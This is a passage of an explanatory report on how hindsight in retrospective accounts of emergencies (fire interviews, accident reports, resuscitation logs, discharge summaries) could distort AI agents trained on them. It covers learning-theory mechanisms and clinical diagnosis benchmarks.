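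These interviews are retrospective accounts too. *Critical Decision Method*, a page on Gary Klein's website, calls the method "a retrospective interview strategy". Most of the fires had happened less than a year before the interviews, but four had happened more than five years before, and Klein and MacGregor acknowledge that people had usually thought about and discussed such incidents since. The officer in the burning house knew, when interviewed, that the floor had collapsed. Officers who left a building because of a similar feeling and saw nothing happen would be less likely to choose that fire for an interview. The researchers also judged much of the time pressure from the timelines, and they did not formally test whether two people would classify the same decision the same way.

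To avoid simply confirming their own expectations, the interviewers asked first about rules and comparisons between options, and turned to other explanations only when an officer could not describe any. Helmet-camera footage later supported their findings without relying on anyone's memory. It showed commanders moving straight from assessment to action, but it could not confirm what the officers had noticed or thought.

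The most detailed descriptions of what experts notice in an emergency come from interviews with people who already knew how it ended. The questions were designed to take them back to each moment. A good interview may therefore contain more of the decision context than a recording does, which qualifies the argument that models should learn from live records.

### How accident reports rearrange events

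Most accident reports are written for a different purpose, and Sidney Dekker, a researcher on human error, has described how this affects the evidence. In December 1995 an American Airlines jet flew into a mountain near Cali, Colombia. The official report attributed some of the crew's errors to haste, citing the captain's request to keep the speed up during the descent and a four-second exchange more than ten minutes later in which the two pilots agreed to land on a different runway.

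Dekker (2002), in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*, objects that investigators had picked such fragments from more than half an hour of flying and put them side by side. The pilots had their own reasons for each remark when they made it, and they said and did other things in between. The haste was real, since the first officer did say they would have to "scramble to get down". But the report lines up and labels signs of haste that the pilots encountered scattered among everything else.

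Dekker's second criticism is that investigators who search the manuals after a crash can nearly always find a rule that somebody broke. The Cali report noted that one pilot had made a computer entry without checking it or getting the other pilot's approval, contrary to procedures. But crews also depart from written procedures on flights that land safely, so a breach alone does little to explain a crash. The alarming cables from quiet years raised the same problem.

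Reports also list information that the crew should have noticed. After the Cali crash, Boeing named several instruments that would have shown the aircraft turning left, including the map display and the heading indicators. Investigators know that the aircraft hit a mountain, so they also know which instruments mattered. Dekker responds with a distinction from David Woods, another researcher on human error (not the Woods who edited the Apollo transcripts), that information can be physically available without being observable to a busy person whose attention is elsewhere.

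An AI agent that learned mainly from such reports would see the relevant facts already separated from the irrelevant ones and the right rule already chosen. Dekker raises a related concern that people who learn something from books in neat, static pieces may fail to use it in a changing situation.

Dekker recommends that investigators place each action on a timeline, work out what the person was trying to do and could observe, and ask why the action made sense at the time. This resembles Klein's interview method, but investigators can use it even when the people involved are dead. Dekker concedes that the result is a tentative story, and that asking what might have prevented an accident can help prevent the next one. He gives examples but does not measure how common these faults are. A decision can make sense to the person making it and still be bad, and a learner needs to be told when it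 is.

### Errors in live logs

A machine recorded what the Apollo controllers in Houston said, so nobody had to write it down. But many live logs depend on somebody writing while busy with the emergency. Hospitals have checked how well this works when a patient's heart stops and staff have to record the times of chest compressions, drugs and electric shocks within a few hectic minutes.

*Discrepancies between Retrospective Review of “Real-Time” Electronic Health Record Documentation and Prospective Observer Documentation* (2023) covers 52 cardiac arrests in one intensive care unit. For each, it compares the hospital's electronic record, which staff were meant to fill in as events happened, with notes by an emergency team member acting as observer.

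| | Observer | Electronic record | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adrenaline within 5 minutes | 47 patients (90%) | 42 patients (81%) | 0.27 |
| Shock within 2 minutes, where appropriate | 4 patients (27%) | 5 patients (33%) | 0.73 |

Kappa is 0 when two sources agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. The low figure for adrenaline somewhat overstates the disagreement, because kappa tends to be low when nearly every case has the same answer. Still, the team appeared slower to give the drug in the record than in the observer's account. The observer could also make mistakes, so comparing the record with video or a defibrillator's clock would provide stronger evidence.

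*Real-time tablet-based resuscitation documentation by the team leader* gives several reasons for such errors. Treatments follow one another quickly, people's sense of time becomes distorted, and some entries are written afterwards from memory. These entries can look exactly like ones made on the spot. In Germany, the person responsible for the record is usually a senior anaesthetist who is also treating the patient.

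Other entries are missing. *Quality of nursing records in cardiac arrest based on the In-hospital Utstein Style protocol* found that nurses' records contained 68.66 per cent of the required items, and six records had no date. After an effort to improve the records, they contained 76.54 per cent of the items. There is often no other source to check the gaps against. *Evaluation of comprehensiveness and reliability of electronic health records concerning resuscitation efforts* (2021) points out that the electronic record may be the only place where a hospital keeps data on a resuscitation.

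A model trained on these logs would also learn their errors. If staff tend to record a drug later than they give it, the model would learn that the drug is normally given late, and it might estimate incorrectly how much a delay affects survival. If staff leave out steps when they are busiest, the model would learn least about those periods.

The helmet-camera researchers partly solved both problems by replaying the footage to the commanders and asking what they had been thinking at each point. The recording established the order and timing of events, and the commanders described thoughts that a camera could not record, though by then they knew how the incident had ended.

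## What learning theory predicts for an agent trained on finished stories

The fourth premise of the argument is that a machine trained on retrospective accounts inherits their distortions. Learning theory, the mathematical study of what a learner can get from its data, helps predict the errors that would result.

Errors could arise in three ways. Writers choose which emergencies to describe, developers often train agents to imitate attempts that succeeded, and narrators know things that the people in their stories did not. The worked examples below assume a learner that fits its data perfectly, so a bigger model would not remove any of the errors in them.

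### Selection: disasters get written up

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 tense episodes, such as days when a river is dangerously high, 10 end in disaster. A warning sign, perhaps water seeping through a levee, appears before 8 of the 10 disasters, but also in 198 of the other 990 episodes. The sign therefore appears in 206 episodes, 8 of which end in disaster.

Suppose historians describe all 10 disasters and 10 typical quiet episodes. The sign appears in one in five quiet episodes, so it appears in two of the 10 accounts of them.

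| | All 1,000 episodes | The 20 written accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Disasters with the sign | 8 | 8 |
| Quiet episodes with the sign | 198 | 2 |
| Chance of disaster given the sign | 8 in 206 (about 4%) | 8 in 10 (80%) |
| Chance of disaster without the sign | 2 in 794 (about 0.25%) | 2 in 10 (20%) |

Every account could be accurate and the model would still be wrong by a factor of 20. Bayes' rule shows where the error comes from:

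odds after seeing the sign = odds beforehand × (share of disasters with the sign ÷ share of quiet episodes with it)

The ratio in brackets is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 in both columns, so the model correctly learns that the sign quadruples the odds of disaster. But the odds before seeing the sign are 10 to 990 in reality and 10 to 10 in the accounts, so the model overestimates the danger with or without the sign.

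Whether this does harm depends on the costs. Suppose a disaster costs 100 and an evacuation, which prevents the whole loss, costs 10. Evacuating is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is above 10 per cent. An agent that puts it at 80 per cent would evacuate all 206 times, spending 2,060 to prevent losses of 800. If an evacuation cost only 2, evacuating every time would be right, and the agent's mistaken estimate would make no difference.

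Writers also choose which details to include, and the resulting bias is harder to correct. Facts about poor tsunami protection entered the Fukushima article only after the disaster. If accounts of quiet episodes mentioned the sign only half the times it appeared, the ratio would rise from 4 to 8, and the model would put the chance of disaster at 8 in 9. Giving the model the true rate of disasters would no longer be enough to fix its estimate, because the ratio would be wrong too.

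Live records are also selective. Only large wildfires get an ICS-209 form, but the first form exists whether or not the fire later destroys a town, so the outcome has much less influence on which fires enter the archive.

### Conditioning on success: learning from lucky winners

Developers often gather many attempts at a task, keep the successful ones, and train a model to imitate them. Alternatively, they label every attempt with its result, train the model on all of them, and then ask it for a good result, as with the Decision Transformer in 2021.

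Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, explained why imitating successful episodes can fail when results depend partly on chance. Suppose one option always pays 6, and another pays 10 with a probability of 30 per cent and otherwise nothing. Every episode that paid 10 was a gamble, so a model asked to imitate those episodes will always gamble. It will earn 3 on average when it could have had 6. The data also include the losing gambles, but these are recorded under a result of 0, so the model does not use them when asked for a result of 10.

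In a similar game that Paster and colleagues built, the safe option always gave a reward of 1, but a Decision Transformer averaged −0.02. More data would not have helped. They proved that a model trained this way can reliably reach a goal only if knowing that an episode reached it gives no extra information about how chance events turned out. Their method groups episodes by behaviour and labels each group with its average result. In the example above, the labels would be 6 for the sure option and 3 for the gamble, so a model asked for the best result would take the sure option.

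A later proof by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, summarised in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), shows that this kind of imitation finds the best behaviour only under strong assumptions, including that chance plays almost no part and that the data cover expert behaviour. Few emergencies would meet the first assumption.

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) is more favourable, proving that exact imitation of successes never makes performance worse, as long as the definition of success matches what one really wants. In the example, the harm comes from counting only a payoff of 10 as success. A definition that meets Russo's condition would count a payoff of 6 as a success 60 per cent of the time and a payoff of 10 every time. If the original players chose each option equally often, two-thirds of the successes would then come from the sure option.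 A model imitating them would choose it two-thirds of the time, raising the average payoff from 4.5 to 5, and another round would raise it to 5.4.

Training on text alone does not produce this mechanism, because ordinary training does not filter out failures. It would matter if a developer trained an agent on celebrated rescues or told it to act like a famous commander. The agent could then overestimate the danger because of selection and also overrate bold remedies because of the rescues. These errors would not cancel out, so the agent might evacuate a safe town by a reckless route.

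Imitating winners can also make an agent too cautious. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever the player does next, and every other sequence loses. If the recorded players chose at random, two-thirds of the winners started with a heart, so a model imitating winners usually does the same. In effect, it chooses its first move as though a random player will make the rest. If it started with a diamond, it would win every time, because imitating winners would then lead it to choose diamonds in the next two rounds.

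An agent trained on records of emergencies could avoid a good plan for the same reason, if the plan needs several correct steps in a row and the people in the records usually got one of them wrong.

### Hidden information: the narrator knew more

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company DeepMind, analyses what happens when a model imitates someone who had information the model lacks. In its example, one box holds a prize and another holds a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that one. A model sees many records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but never what the expert knew beforehand.

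The model learns that each box is opened half the time and that the prize is always inside. As predictions about the expert, both are correct. But if the model has to choose for itself, it picks a box at random and still expects the prize with certainty:

P(prize | the expert opened this box) = 1

P(prize | do(open this box)) = 1/2

The "do" marks an action taken without the expert's knowledge. The expert's choice is evidence about where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues call it a self-delusion when the model treats its own guess as the same kind of evidence.

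An emergency agent could make the same mistake. In finished accounts, engineers close valve B because valve B was leaking. An agent trained on those accounts might not know which valve is leaking and close valve B on a guess. Its record of events then includes closing valve B, which in the accounts nearly always meant that valve B was leaking.

Another of their examples shows why the agent might then persist. There are five slot machines. The best pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. A somewhat careless expert plays the best machine 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent of the time. Suppose a model imitating this expert plays machine 3 and loses. The loss should divide the odds that machine 3 is the best, compared with any other machine, by three. But if the model treats its own choice as though the expert had made it, the choice multiplies those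 odds by six. The net effect is:

(0.6 ÷ 0.1) × (0.25 ÷ 0.75) = 2

Every losing play therefore doubles the odds the model gives to machine 3. In one simulated run, the model played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won only five times, although machine 1 was the best. Models that treated their own choices correctly tried several machines and mostly settled on the best one.

Neither a larger model nor more data from the expert would remove this error. But the error matters little when the agent's observations reveal what the expert knew. For example, if a gauge shows which valve is leaking, the agent does not need to guess.

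Douglas and colleagues tested whether practice helps, using a simulated padlock with 15 switches. The correct settings of ten switches never changed, but those of the other five changed every game, and only the expert players knew them. A model trained on the experts' games wrongly predicted that the lock would open after it had flipped the last switches. Further training on its own games, with failures marked as failures, mostly corrected this prediction and did little to help the model open the lock. The researchers' measure of this delusion fell from 1.39 to 0.18, while the success rate rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent.

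#### Mistaking an effect for a cause

An imitator can also learn the wrong rule from information that it does have. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a model that learns to drive from recordings in which a dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The model learns to brake when the light is on. This rule predicts the recorded driver's braking very well, but on the road the light stays off until the model brakes, so the model does not brake for pedestrians and drives worse than one that cannot see the dashboard.

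They also cite an earlier driving simulation in which one model received its car's past positions and another did not. The model that received them predicted the recorded driver's actions better but crashed about twice as often.

Many words in retrospective accounts are like a brake light, which comes on because the driver is already braking. Officials declare an emergency when they decide to act, and writers call an event a crisis once they know it was one. An agent could learn to act decisively when those words appear. But real life, as Thomas Schelling remarked, has no musical background, and in a real emergency the agent might have to act before anyone has used them.

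Researchers are still working on this problem. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses a common form, in which a model learns to repeat its previous action. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of a person's gaze to steer the model towards what mattered to that person. Such recordings capture part of the decision context that no later account could supply.

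Other researchers try to recover an expert's reasons from fixed recordings. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, report two methods that learned long tasks in which hidden factors had influenced the expert, while every method that ignored cause and effect failed. But such methods need assumptions about how the hidden factors work. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) acknowledges that its assumptions do not hold in all real situations.

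#### Teachers who can see the answer

*Racing the Clock* (Meher, He and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated robots to find as many objects of one kind as possible, such as chairs, in a limited number of steps. Some robots learned from a teacher that knew where every object was. Others learned from a teacher that did not know what was in a room until it went in, and so had to search based on what such rooms usually contain. The informed teacher found more objects itself, but in unfamiliar homes its students found 65.5 per cent of the objects, compared with 72.7 per cent for the searching teacher's students. The test used only ten homes, but the searching teacher's students did better at every number of steps tested. The informed teacher had never shown its students how to choose a room without knowing what was in it.

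*RAIL* (2026) also studies teachers that see more than their students. It calls the resulting difference an "irreducible imitation gap", which students cannot close by copying their teachers more accurately.

The closest parallel to a writer with hindsight is a language model that can see the solution to a math problem. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) had a model write out its reasoning on 100 difficult problems, with and without a correct solution in view. They counted how often it used ten words that often express doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps".

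| | Without the solution | With the solution in view |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 30% | 98% |
| Average length in tokens | 13,054 | 1,873 |
| Doubt words per answer | 182.5 | 8.8 |
| Doubt words per 1,000 tokens | 14.0 | 4.7 |

The last row, calculated from the two above it, shows that shorter answers explain only part of the drop. Kim and colleagues then trained copies of the model on 800 correct answers, either all written with the solution in view or all written without it. The original model scored 54.8 per cent on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. Training on answers written without the solution lowered the score to 51.0 per cent, while training on answers written with it lowered the score to 20.2 per cent.

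*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports a related test in which the models never saw the solutions. Researchers told the models to reason without expressing doubt, kept the correct answers and trained the models on them. After this training, the largest model's score on the same competition fell from 80.0 to 43.3 per cent. So a model seems to reason worse when it is trained not to express doubt, even if the training involves no hindsight.

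The competition has only 30 questions, and Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, warn that chance alone can move scores by as much as 15 points. The drops of about 35 points are too large to be explained by chance alone, but it could explain the results for some of the smaller models in the second study, which answered only two fewer questions correctly. Training with an informed teacher has also improved results in chemistry. Kim and colleagues suggest that it helps when the training covers a narrow range of tasks and hurts when new problems differ from those in training. If so, it would probably suit routine incidents better than unfamiliar disasters.

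### Seven predicted deficits

These mechanisms predict that an agent trained only on finished stories would have the following weaknesses. Some of these predictions are much firmer than others.

1. **It raises too many false alarms.** This follows directly from selection. In the river example, the agent would expect 20 per cent of its alarms to be false, and the true figure would be 96 per cent. It would also see too much danger on days with no warning sign.

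2. **Its doubt is poorly calibrated.** A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. An agent that has mostly read confident explanations should be too sure of its own. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, compared models that learned to recommend flights. One learned from the customer's actual choices, which only hindsight could reveal, and another from the best guesses of an adviser who did not know them. The first matched the choice that Bayes' rule recommends 69 per cent of the time, and the second 84 per cent. The second model's uncertainty also followed the adviser's more closely.

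3. **It chooses badly what to find out.** Narrators who know the answer have no need to look for it. Selection makes this worse. With the river costs above, a perfect check on whether the levee will fail is worth about 3.5, because it avoids nearly all the expected loss. An agent that puts the risk at 80 per cent would pay only 2 for it, because it already plans to evacuate. If the check cost 3, the agent would wrongly skip it.

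4. **It trusts reports too much.** Suppose 30 of every 100 reports in real emergencies are wrong, and a history keeps all 70 correct reports but only 3 of the wrong ones. Reports in the history are then 96 per cent reliable. If two reports conflict and a third breaks the tie, the agent would be 96 per cent sure of the majority view when it should be 70 per cent sure. These numbers are invented, but NASA's summary of Apollo 13 left out most of the misleading readings.

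5. **It misjudges when to wait.** Overconfidence would make the agent act too early, before a useful reading arrives. Mistaking an official declaration for a cause would make it act too late. Theory does not say which error would be more common, so a fair test would need some cases where waiting helps and others where it is costly.

6. **It is slow to revise a view.** An agent that treats its own actions as evidence could become more confident in a diagnosis each time the remedy fails, as with the slot machines. It might also simply repeat its last action. This should be worst when the agent has few informative observations. In the flight experiment, the model trained on customers' actual choices did revise its recommendations as evidence arrived, though less accurately than the other.

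7. **It overlooks options that nobody tried.** *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) notes that an imitator never sees the results of actions the expert did not take. Under the exact imitation that Russo studied, an action with a probability of zero in the records keeps a probability of zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that an imitator may also fail when the best course combines parts of several recorded attempts. Retrospective accounts have an advantage here, however. Klein's fire officer thought of tying a rope around the woman's wrists only after the rescue, so a later review might suggest it when a live log could not.

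The predictions about false alarms and options nobody tried need the fewest assumptions. The prediction about revising views depends on an agent confusing its own actions with an expert's, and developers now commonly give agents practice that should reduce this confusion. None of the predictions includes an estimate of how large a deficit would be in a real model, which has also been trained on live news, engineers' messages and statistics.

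### Can a model work out what the story leaves out?

A capable model might learn to infer from a finished story how the decisions were actually made, just as a person who reads a polished proof can often work out how the mathematician found it.

Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, treat web text as the compressed result of a longer thought process. They had a larger model read mathematical web pages and write the missing background and reasoning before each passage. They then trained a small model on the pages and these inferred thoughts.

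| What the small model trained on | Score on MATH, a set of competition problems |
|---|---|
| The original pages, repeated | 5.7% |
| A much larger set of new pages | 11.2% |
| Paraphrases with reasoning added | 19.4% |
| The original pages with inferred thoughts | 25.4% |

Some of the improvement may have come from the larger model's own knowledge of mathematics. But in another experiment, after brief initial help from the larger model, the small model wrote the thoughts itself and kept improving for at least three rounds. This is good evidence that a model can learn more from a finished text than what is written in it, and it weakens the claim that a model must lack whatever its sources leave out.

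These results seem to conflict with those of Kim and colleagues, who also trained models on reasoning written by a model that could see what came next. The difference is probably due to how well the models reasoned before this training. The small model could solve hardly any problems, so tidy explanations taught it useful steps. The model in the other experiment already reasoned fairly well, and tidy explanations made it check its own work less. An emergency agent built on a strong modern model would be more like the second model.

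Mathematics also suits this method unusually well. A proof puts tight limits on the reasoning that could have produced it, and a wrong guess often leads to a wrong answer that a program can detect. An order to evacuate could have followed from many different states of mind, and the evacuation's success would not reveal which one the commander was in. A model asked to fill in the commander's thoughts might describe the commander as clearly seeing a danger that nobody had seen. Ruan and colleagues tested only mathematical text, so it is unknown how often this would happen.

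A model could also discount hindsight, as people in one of the earlier experiments did when asked for a foresight judgment. In the river example, disasters occur in only 1 per cent of tense episodes. A model given that figure could correct its starting odds and reach the right answer, 4 per cent. The 1 per cent figure could come from an official count of high-water days, without any live records.

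Bayes' rule also shows when neither approach can work. Let z₁ and z₂ be two possible decision contexts, and x the finished account:

P(z₁ | x) ÷ P(z₂ | x) = [P(x | z₁) ÷ P(x | z₂)] × [P(z₁) ÷ P(z₂)]

If a writer would have produced the same account in both cases, the first ratio on the right is 1 and the account doesn't help distinguish them. NASA's summary might read the same whether the controllers had suspected the sensors for one minute or fourteen. A model could then estimate which was true only from what it had learned elsewhere about how controllers behave.

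Such a guess may be good enough, because an agent needs to know how often strange readings come from faulty sensors and how engineers find out, not what Liebergot thought in 1970. It could learn this from a modest number of live records, and by comparing them with later accounts it could also learn what those accounts tend to omit. It could then make better use of thousands of accounts for which no live record survives. The method should therefore work best where some emergencies have both kinds of record and writers leave out similar things each time.

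Where no such records exist, greater intelligence cannot make up for their absence. Suppose the world had seen only 20 tense episodes, 10 of which ended in disaster, and historians had described all 20. Their accounts could be identical to the 20 that historians chose from 1,000 in the river example. The warning sign would mean an 80 per cent chance of disaster if there had been only 20 episodes, but a 4 per cent chance if there had been 1,000. A model could not distinguish these cases from the 20 accounts alone, but it could if it also had the total number of tense episodes.

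## Tests that give models a case whole or piece by piece

Theory can suggest what an agent trained on finished stories would get wrong, but to measure the effect, researchers need an early and a late record of the same emergency. Hospitals often have both. When a patient reaches an emergency department, a triage nurse records the main complaint, takes a few readings and judges how urgent the case is. Days later, a doctor who knows the diagnosis writes a discharge summary. Researchers can give a language model either record and see how often it finds the right diagnosis.

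### The same patients before and after diagnosis

In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) selected 27,489 emergency admissions, covering 50 common kinds of diagnosis, from MIMIC-IV, a large collection of anonymised records from a hospital in Boston. Their main comparison used 1,053 of these patients. Four fairly small language models read descriptions of each patient and chose among the 50 kinds of diagnosis. Random guessing would be right 2 per cent of the time.

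| What the models read | Correct diagnoses | Correct after deleting diagnostic terms |
|---|---|---|
| Sex and main complaint | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Arrival-time record (triage notes and earlier medical history) | 25.4% | 21.4% |
| Benchmark-style summary | 39.7% | 36.1% |
| Patient's history from the discharge summary | 45.3% | 41.7% |

Zhu and colleagues made the third kind of text by copying a method for building benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems. A language model rewrites the discharge notes as a description of the patient before the hospital stay, and a filter rejects any description that states the diagnosis. The filter rejected about a third of the descriptions, but 47 per cent of those it passed still contained a diagnostic term.

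Deleting those leftover terms from every text lowered all the scores by three to five percentage points but left the differences between the texts almost unchanged, so the terms did not explain the gap. Other words still revealed the diagnosis. "Melena", for example, means black stools, a sign of bleeding in the gut, but a list of disease names would not include it.

The summaries are also written as stories, while triage notes are fragments, so the models might have done better on the summaries only because stories are easier to follow. To check this, the researchers had the same language model rewrite the arrival-time records as stories, with the same instructions. Accuracy rose by only 1.5 points. They then repeated the main comparison on 1,091 other patients, having recorded in advance that both gaps had to be at least 5 points. Accuracy was 11.1 points higher with the benchmark-style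 summaries than with the arrival-time records, and 18.1 points higher with the discharge histories. When the question was worded differently, one model's gaps shrank from 14.9 and 20.7 points to 10.0 and 7.1, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

The gap was widest for conditions that doctors usually confirm with a scan or a procedure. The summaries raised accuracy by 48 points for a blocked intestine and 34 for a stroke caused by a blocked artery. They did not help with headaches or nausea, where the diagnosis is nearly the same as the patient's complaint.

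Zhu and colleagues call the gap an upper bound on hindsight and use an invented example to show why. A 68-year-old woman arrives complaining of weakness. Her discharge summary adds that she had had black, tarry stools for two days and was taking ibuprofen daily, which together suggest bleeding in the gut. She may have told the first doctor this within minutes. The details would reflect hindsight only if nobody asked about them until a test had found the bleeding, and whoever wrote the summary then included them because they explained it. MIMIC-IV has no notes that emergency doctors wrote at the time, so the researchers could not tell these possibilities apart.

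The bound is not perfectly strict, because the arrival-time record's section on earlier illnesses came from the discharge summary. Any hindsight in that section would make the gap look too small. The larger uncertainty is how much a doctor could have learned by asking.

The result resembles the Wikipedia experiments, in which hindsight entered through the choice of facts even when the wording was neutral. It also gives an idea of how much an author's hindsight helps the reader. A simple word-counting program correctly predicted the diagnosis from the discharge history for 55.9 per cent of patients. A similar program that read all the real examination results, but not the history, was right for 40.0 per cent. Some of the difference does not come from hindsight, since a patient with known cancer arrives with that history. But nearly half of the histories also listed a procedure the patient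 had undergone.

The researchers also let six models order up to eight examinations and see the real results before deciding. They averaged 30.7 per cent when they started from the arrival-time record, 37.9 per cent from the summary and 43.2 per cent from the discharge history. Ordering examinations narrowed the gap between the starting texts but did not close it. The models ranked in almost the same order whichever text they started from, so a benchmark built from summaries could still identify the best model but overstate how well it would do with a new patient.

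### Choosing evidence before and after seeing it

In those tests, someone else chose the facts, but Ling (2026), in *From Hindsight to Foresight*, let the model choose them, either before or after seeing what they were.

The model began with a short description of a patient. In the foresight condition, it requested one piece of information at a time, and a program answered each request with at most one matching fact. In the hindsight condition, the model was given every fact in the case but not the official diagnosis, and it ranked the most useful facts. A fresh run of the model then made a diagnosis from the opening description and the facts obtained or chosen so far.

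| Requests made, or facts chosen | Chosen in foresight | Chosen in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.8% correct | 55.8% correct |
| 3 | 33.1% | 73.5% |
| 6 | 42.0% | 75.7% |
| 12 | 52.5% | 77.3% |

After twelve requests, the model still did worse than it had with a single fact chosen in hindsight.

A quarter of the requests produced a fact the model already had and another 16 per cent produced nothing, so three requests yielded about two new facts on average. When Ling limited the hindsight condition to the number of facts the questioner had obtained, its score fell from 73.5 to 63.0 per cent. These wasted requests therefore explain about a quarter of the gap at that stage.

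Most of the rest depended on which facts the model found. In 65 per cent of cases, the model's six requests missed the fact ranked first in hindsight. Ling then added that fact to cases the model had misdiagnosed. In 33 cases that allowed a full comparison, this corrected the diagnosis 38.8 percentage points more often than adding another fact from the same case. Replacing free-form questions with a menu of 103 things to ask about did not help, so clumsy wording was probably not the main problem.

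This result seems to fit the predicted weakness in choosing what to find out, but the comparison also puts the questioner at a disadvantage. A model that can see the whole case may work out the diagnosis and then pick the facts that point to it. The fresh run can then infer the answer from which facts were picked, even though nobody has named the disease. Suppose one of four tests would settle a case and the opening description gives no clue which. A model choosing in hindsight would pick the right test every time, while the best possible questioner would pick it first only a quarter of the time, a gap of 75 percentage points even though the questioner made no mistake.

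Ling acknowledges that withholding the diagnosis does not remove this advantage, and that part of the gap may be unavoidable. The model had solved 190 of 320 cases when it saw everything at once, and the experiment used 181 of those. This selection makes sense for a study of how models look for evidence, because it excludes diseases the model does not know. But it means the 33.1 and 73.5 per cent figures describe only cases the model could already solve, and its accuracy on ordinary cases would be lower. The paper's main text attributes these figures to GPT-5.5, but its appendix attributes them to DeepSeek V3.2, an older model.

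Even so, some of the failures look avoidable. After a question that repeated a known fact, the model found something new 50 per cent of the time if it switched to another kind of question, such as from symptoms to blood tests, and 17 per cent of the time if it did not. The model chose when to switch, so harder cases may explain part of the difference. In a separate test on 200 cases, a more structured way of asking questions raised diagnostic accuracy by 14.5 points.

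### Revising an estimate as the patient changes

An emergency agent has to form a view and then update it. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026) used MIMIC-IV data to follow 2,000 patients through their first day in intensive care. Half would later need a ventilator. At up to four points in the day, a model read the measurements available by then and estimated the risk that the patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. The model received only readings from before the outcome, which avoids the main problem with discharge summaries.

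At each point after the first, the researchers compared an estimate the model made from the patient's current condition alone with one it made when it also saw its own previous assessment. Seeing the previous assessment made the estimate less accurate in 46 per cent of cases and more accurate in 30 per cent, with no change in the rest. The average error rose in all eight models tested. The pattern was similar when the models predicted whether patients would need drugs to raise their blood pressure.

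One possible explanation is that patients with high early estimates really were getting worse in ways the models misread. To isolate the effect of the earlier estimate, Zeng and Zhang kept the patient's data fixed and changed only the number shown to the model as its previous answer. Raising that number from 10 to 90 per cent raised the new estimate by 26.2 percentage points. These numbers were invented, whereas a forecaster should give some weight to an earlier estimate based on information that is no longer available.

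This is close to the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described, in which a model treats its own output as evidence about the world. It supports the prediction that an agent would be slow to abandon a mistaken view. But when the researchers edited the breathing measurements to make a patient look worse or better, the model still nearly always moved its estimate in the right direction, and it moved the estimate further when the changes were larger.

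The model responded more strongly to bad news than to good news. A large deterioration raised its risk estimate by 45.2 points on average, and a matching improvement lowered it by 25.6. Part of the difference arises because an estimate of 30 per cent has more room to rise than to fall. Correcting for this removed the difference for slight changes but not for moderate or large ones. A model like this would be quick to raise an alarm and slow to cancel it, as we would expect from the selection argument if it had learned mostly from accounts of disasters. But it could also have learned such caution from medical advice, where missing a deterioration usually does more harm than a false alarm.

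The models were poor at the task. Given one patient who would soon need a ventilator and one who would not, the main model would assign the first a higher risk only about 54 or 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. All eight models were small by current standards, and the experiments with edited data used mainly one of them. A model that interpreted the measurements better might rely less on its last answer. A warning that the previous assessment could be wrong slightly reduced the earlier number's influence but increased the average error.

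### When nobody has hindsight

Models can also struggle with information that arrives in stages when the task involves no past event. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions for tasks such as writing code and solving mathematical problems into pieces, which a simulated user revealed over several turns. Across six kinds of task and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, average performance fell by 39 per cent compared with giving the full instructions at once.

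Models did nearly as well as before when they received all the pieces together in a list, so the pieces themselves were not the problem. When the information came in stages, their best attempts got only a little worse, but their results became much less consistent. They tended to guess at missing details, offer a full solution too early, and then build on it after later instructions showed it was wrong.

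That is relevant to the predictions about waiting and revising. It also suggests an explanation unrelated to histories of disasters, which is that developers may have trained these chatbots more on complete questions than on long conversations. The models date from early 2025, and newer ones have been trained more on long tasks, so the 39 per cent figure is probably out of date.

### A system that outperformed doctors

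Some AI systems do very well when they have to gather evidence themselves. In October 2026, *Science* published a study of MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that works through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft announced it in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The scores below appear in a Korean news report by 박 (2026), *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*.

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Doctors |
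|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% with textbooks and internet searches, 22% without |
| Typical US emergency admissions | 80% | 47% |

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the system and the test on journal cases. Each case starts with two or three sentences about a patient. A second language model, called the gatekeeper, has the full published case and reveals a finding only when someone asks for it. A third model grades the final diagnosis, and the researchers add up what the tests would have cost.

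MAI-DxO makes one language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, another picks tests that would distinguish between them, and a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The other two watch the cost and check for mistakes. The third role addresses a weakness like the one Zeng and Zhang found. According to 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese feature on the MAI-DxO study, the researchers found that models without these roles sometimes stuck with their first idea.

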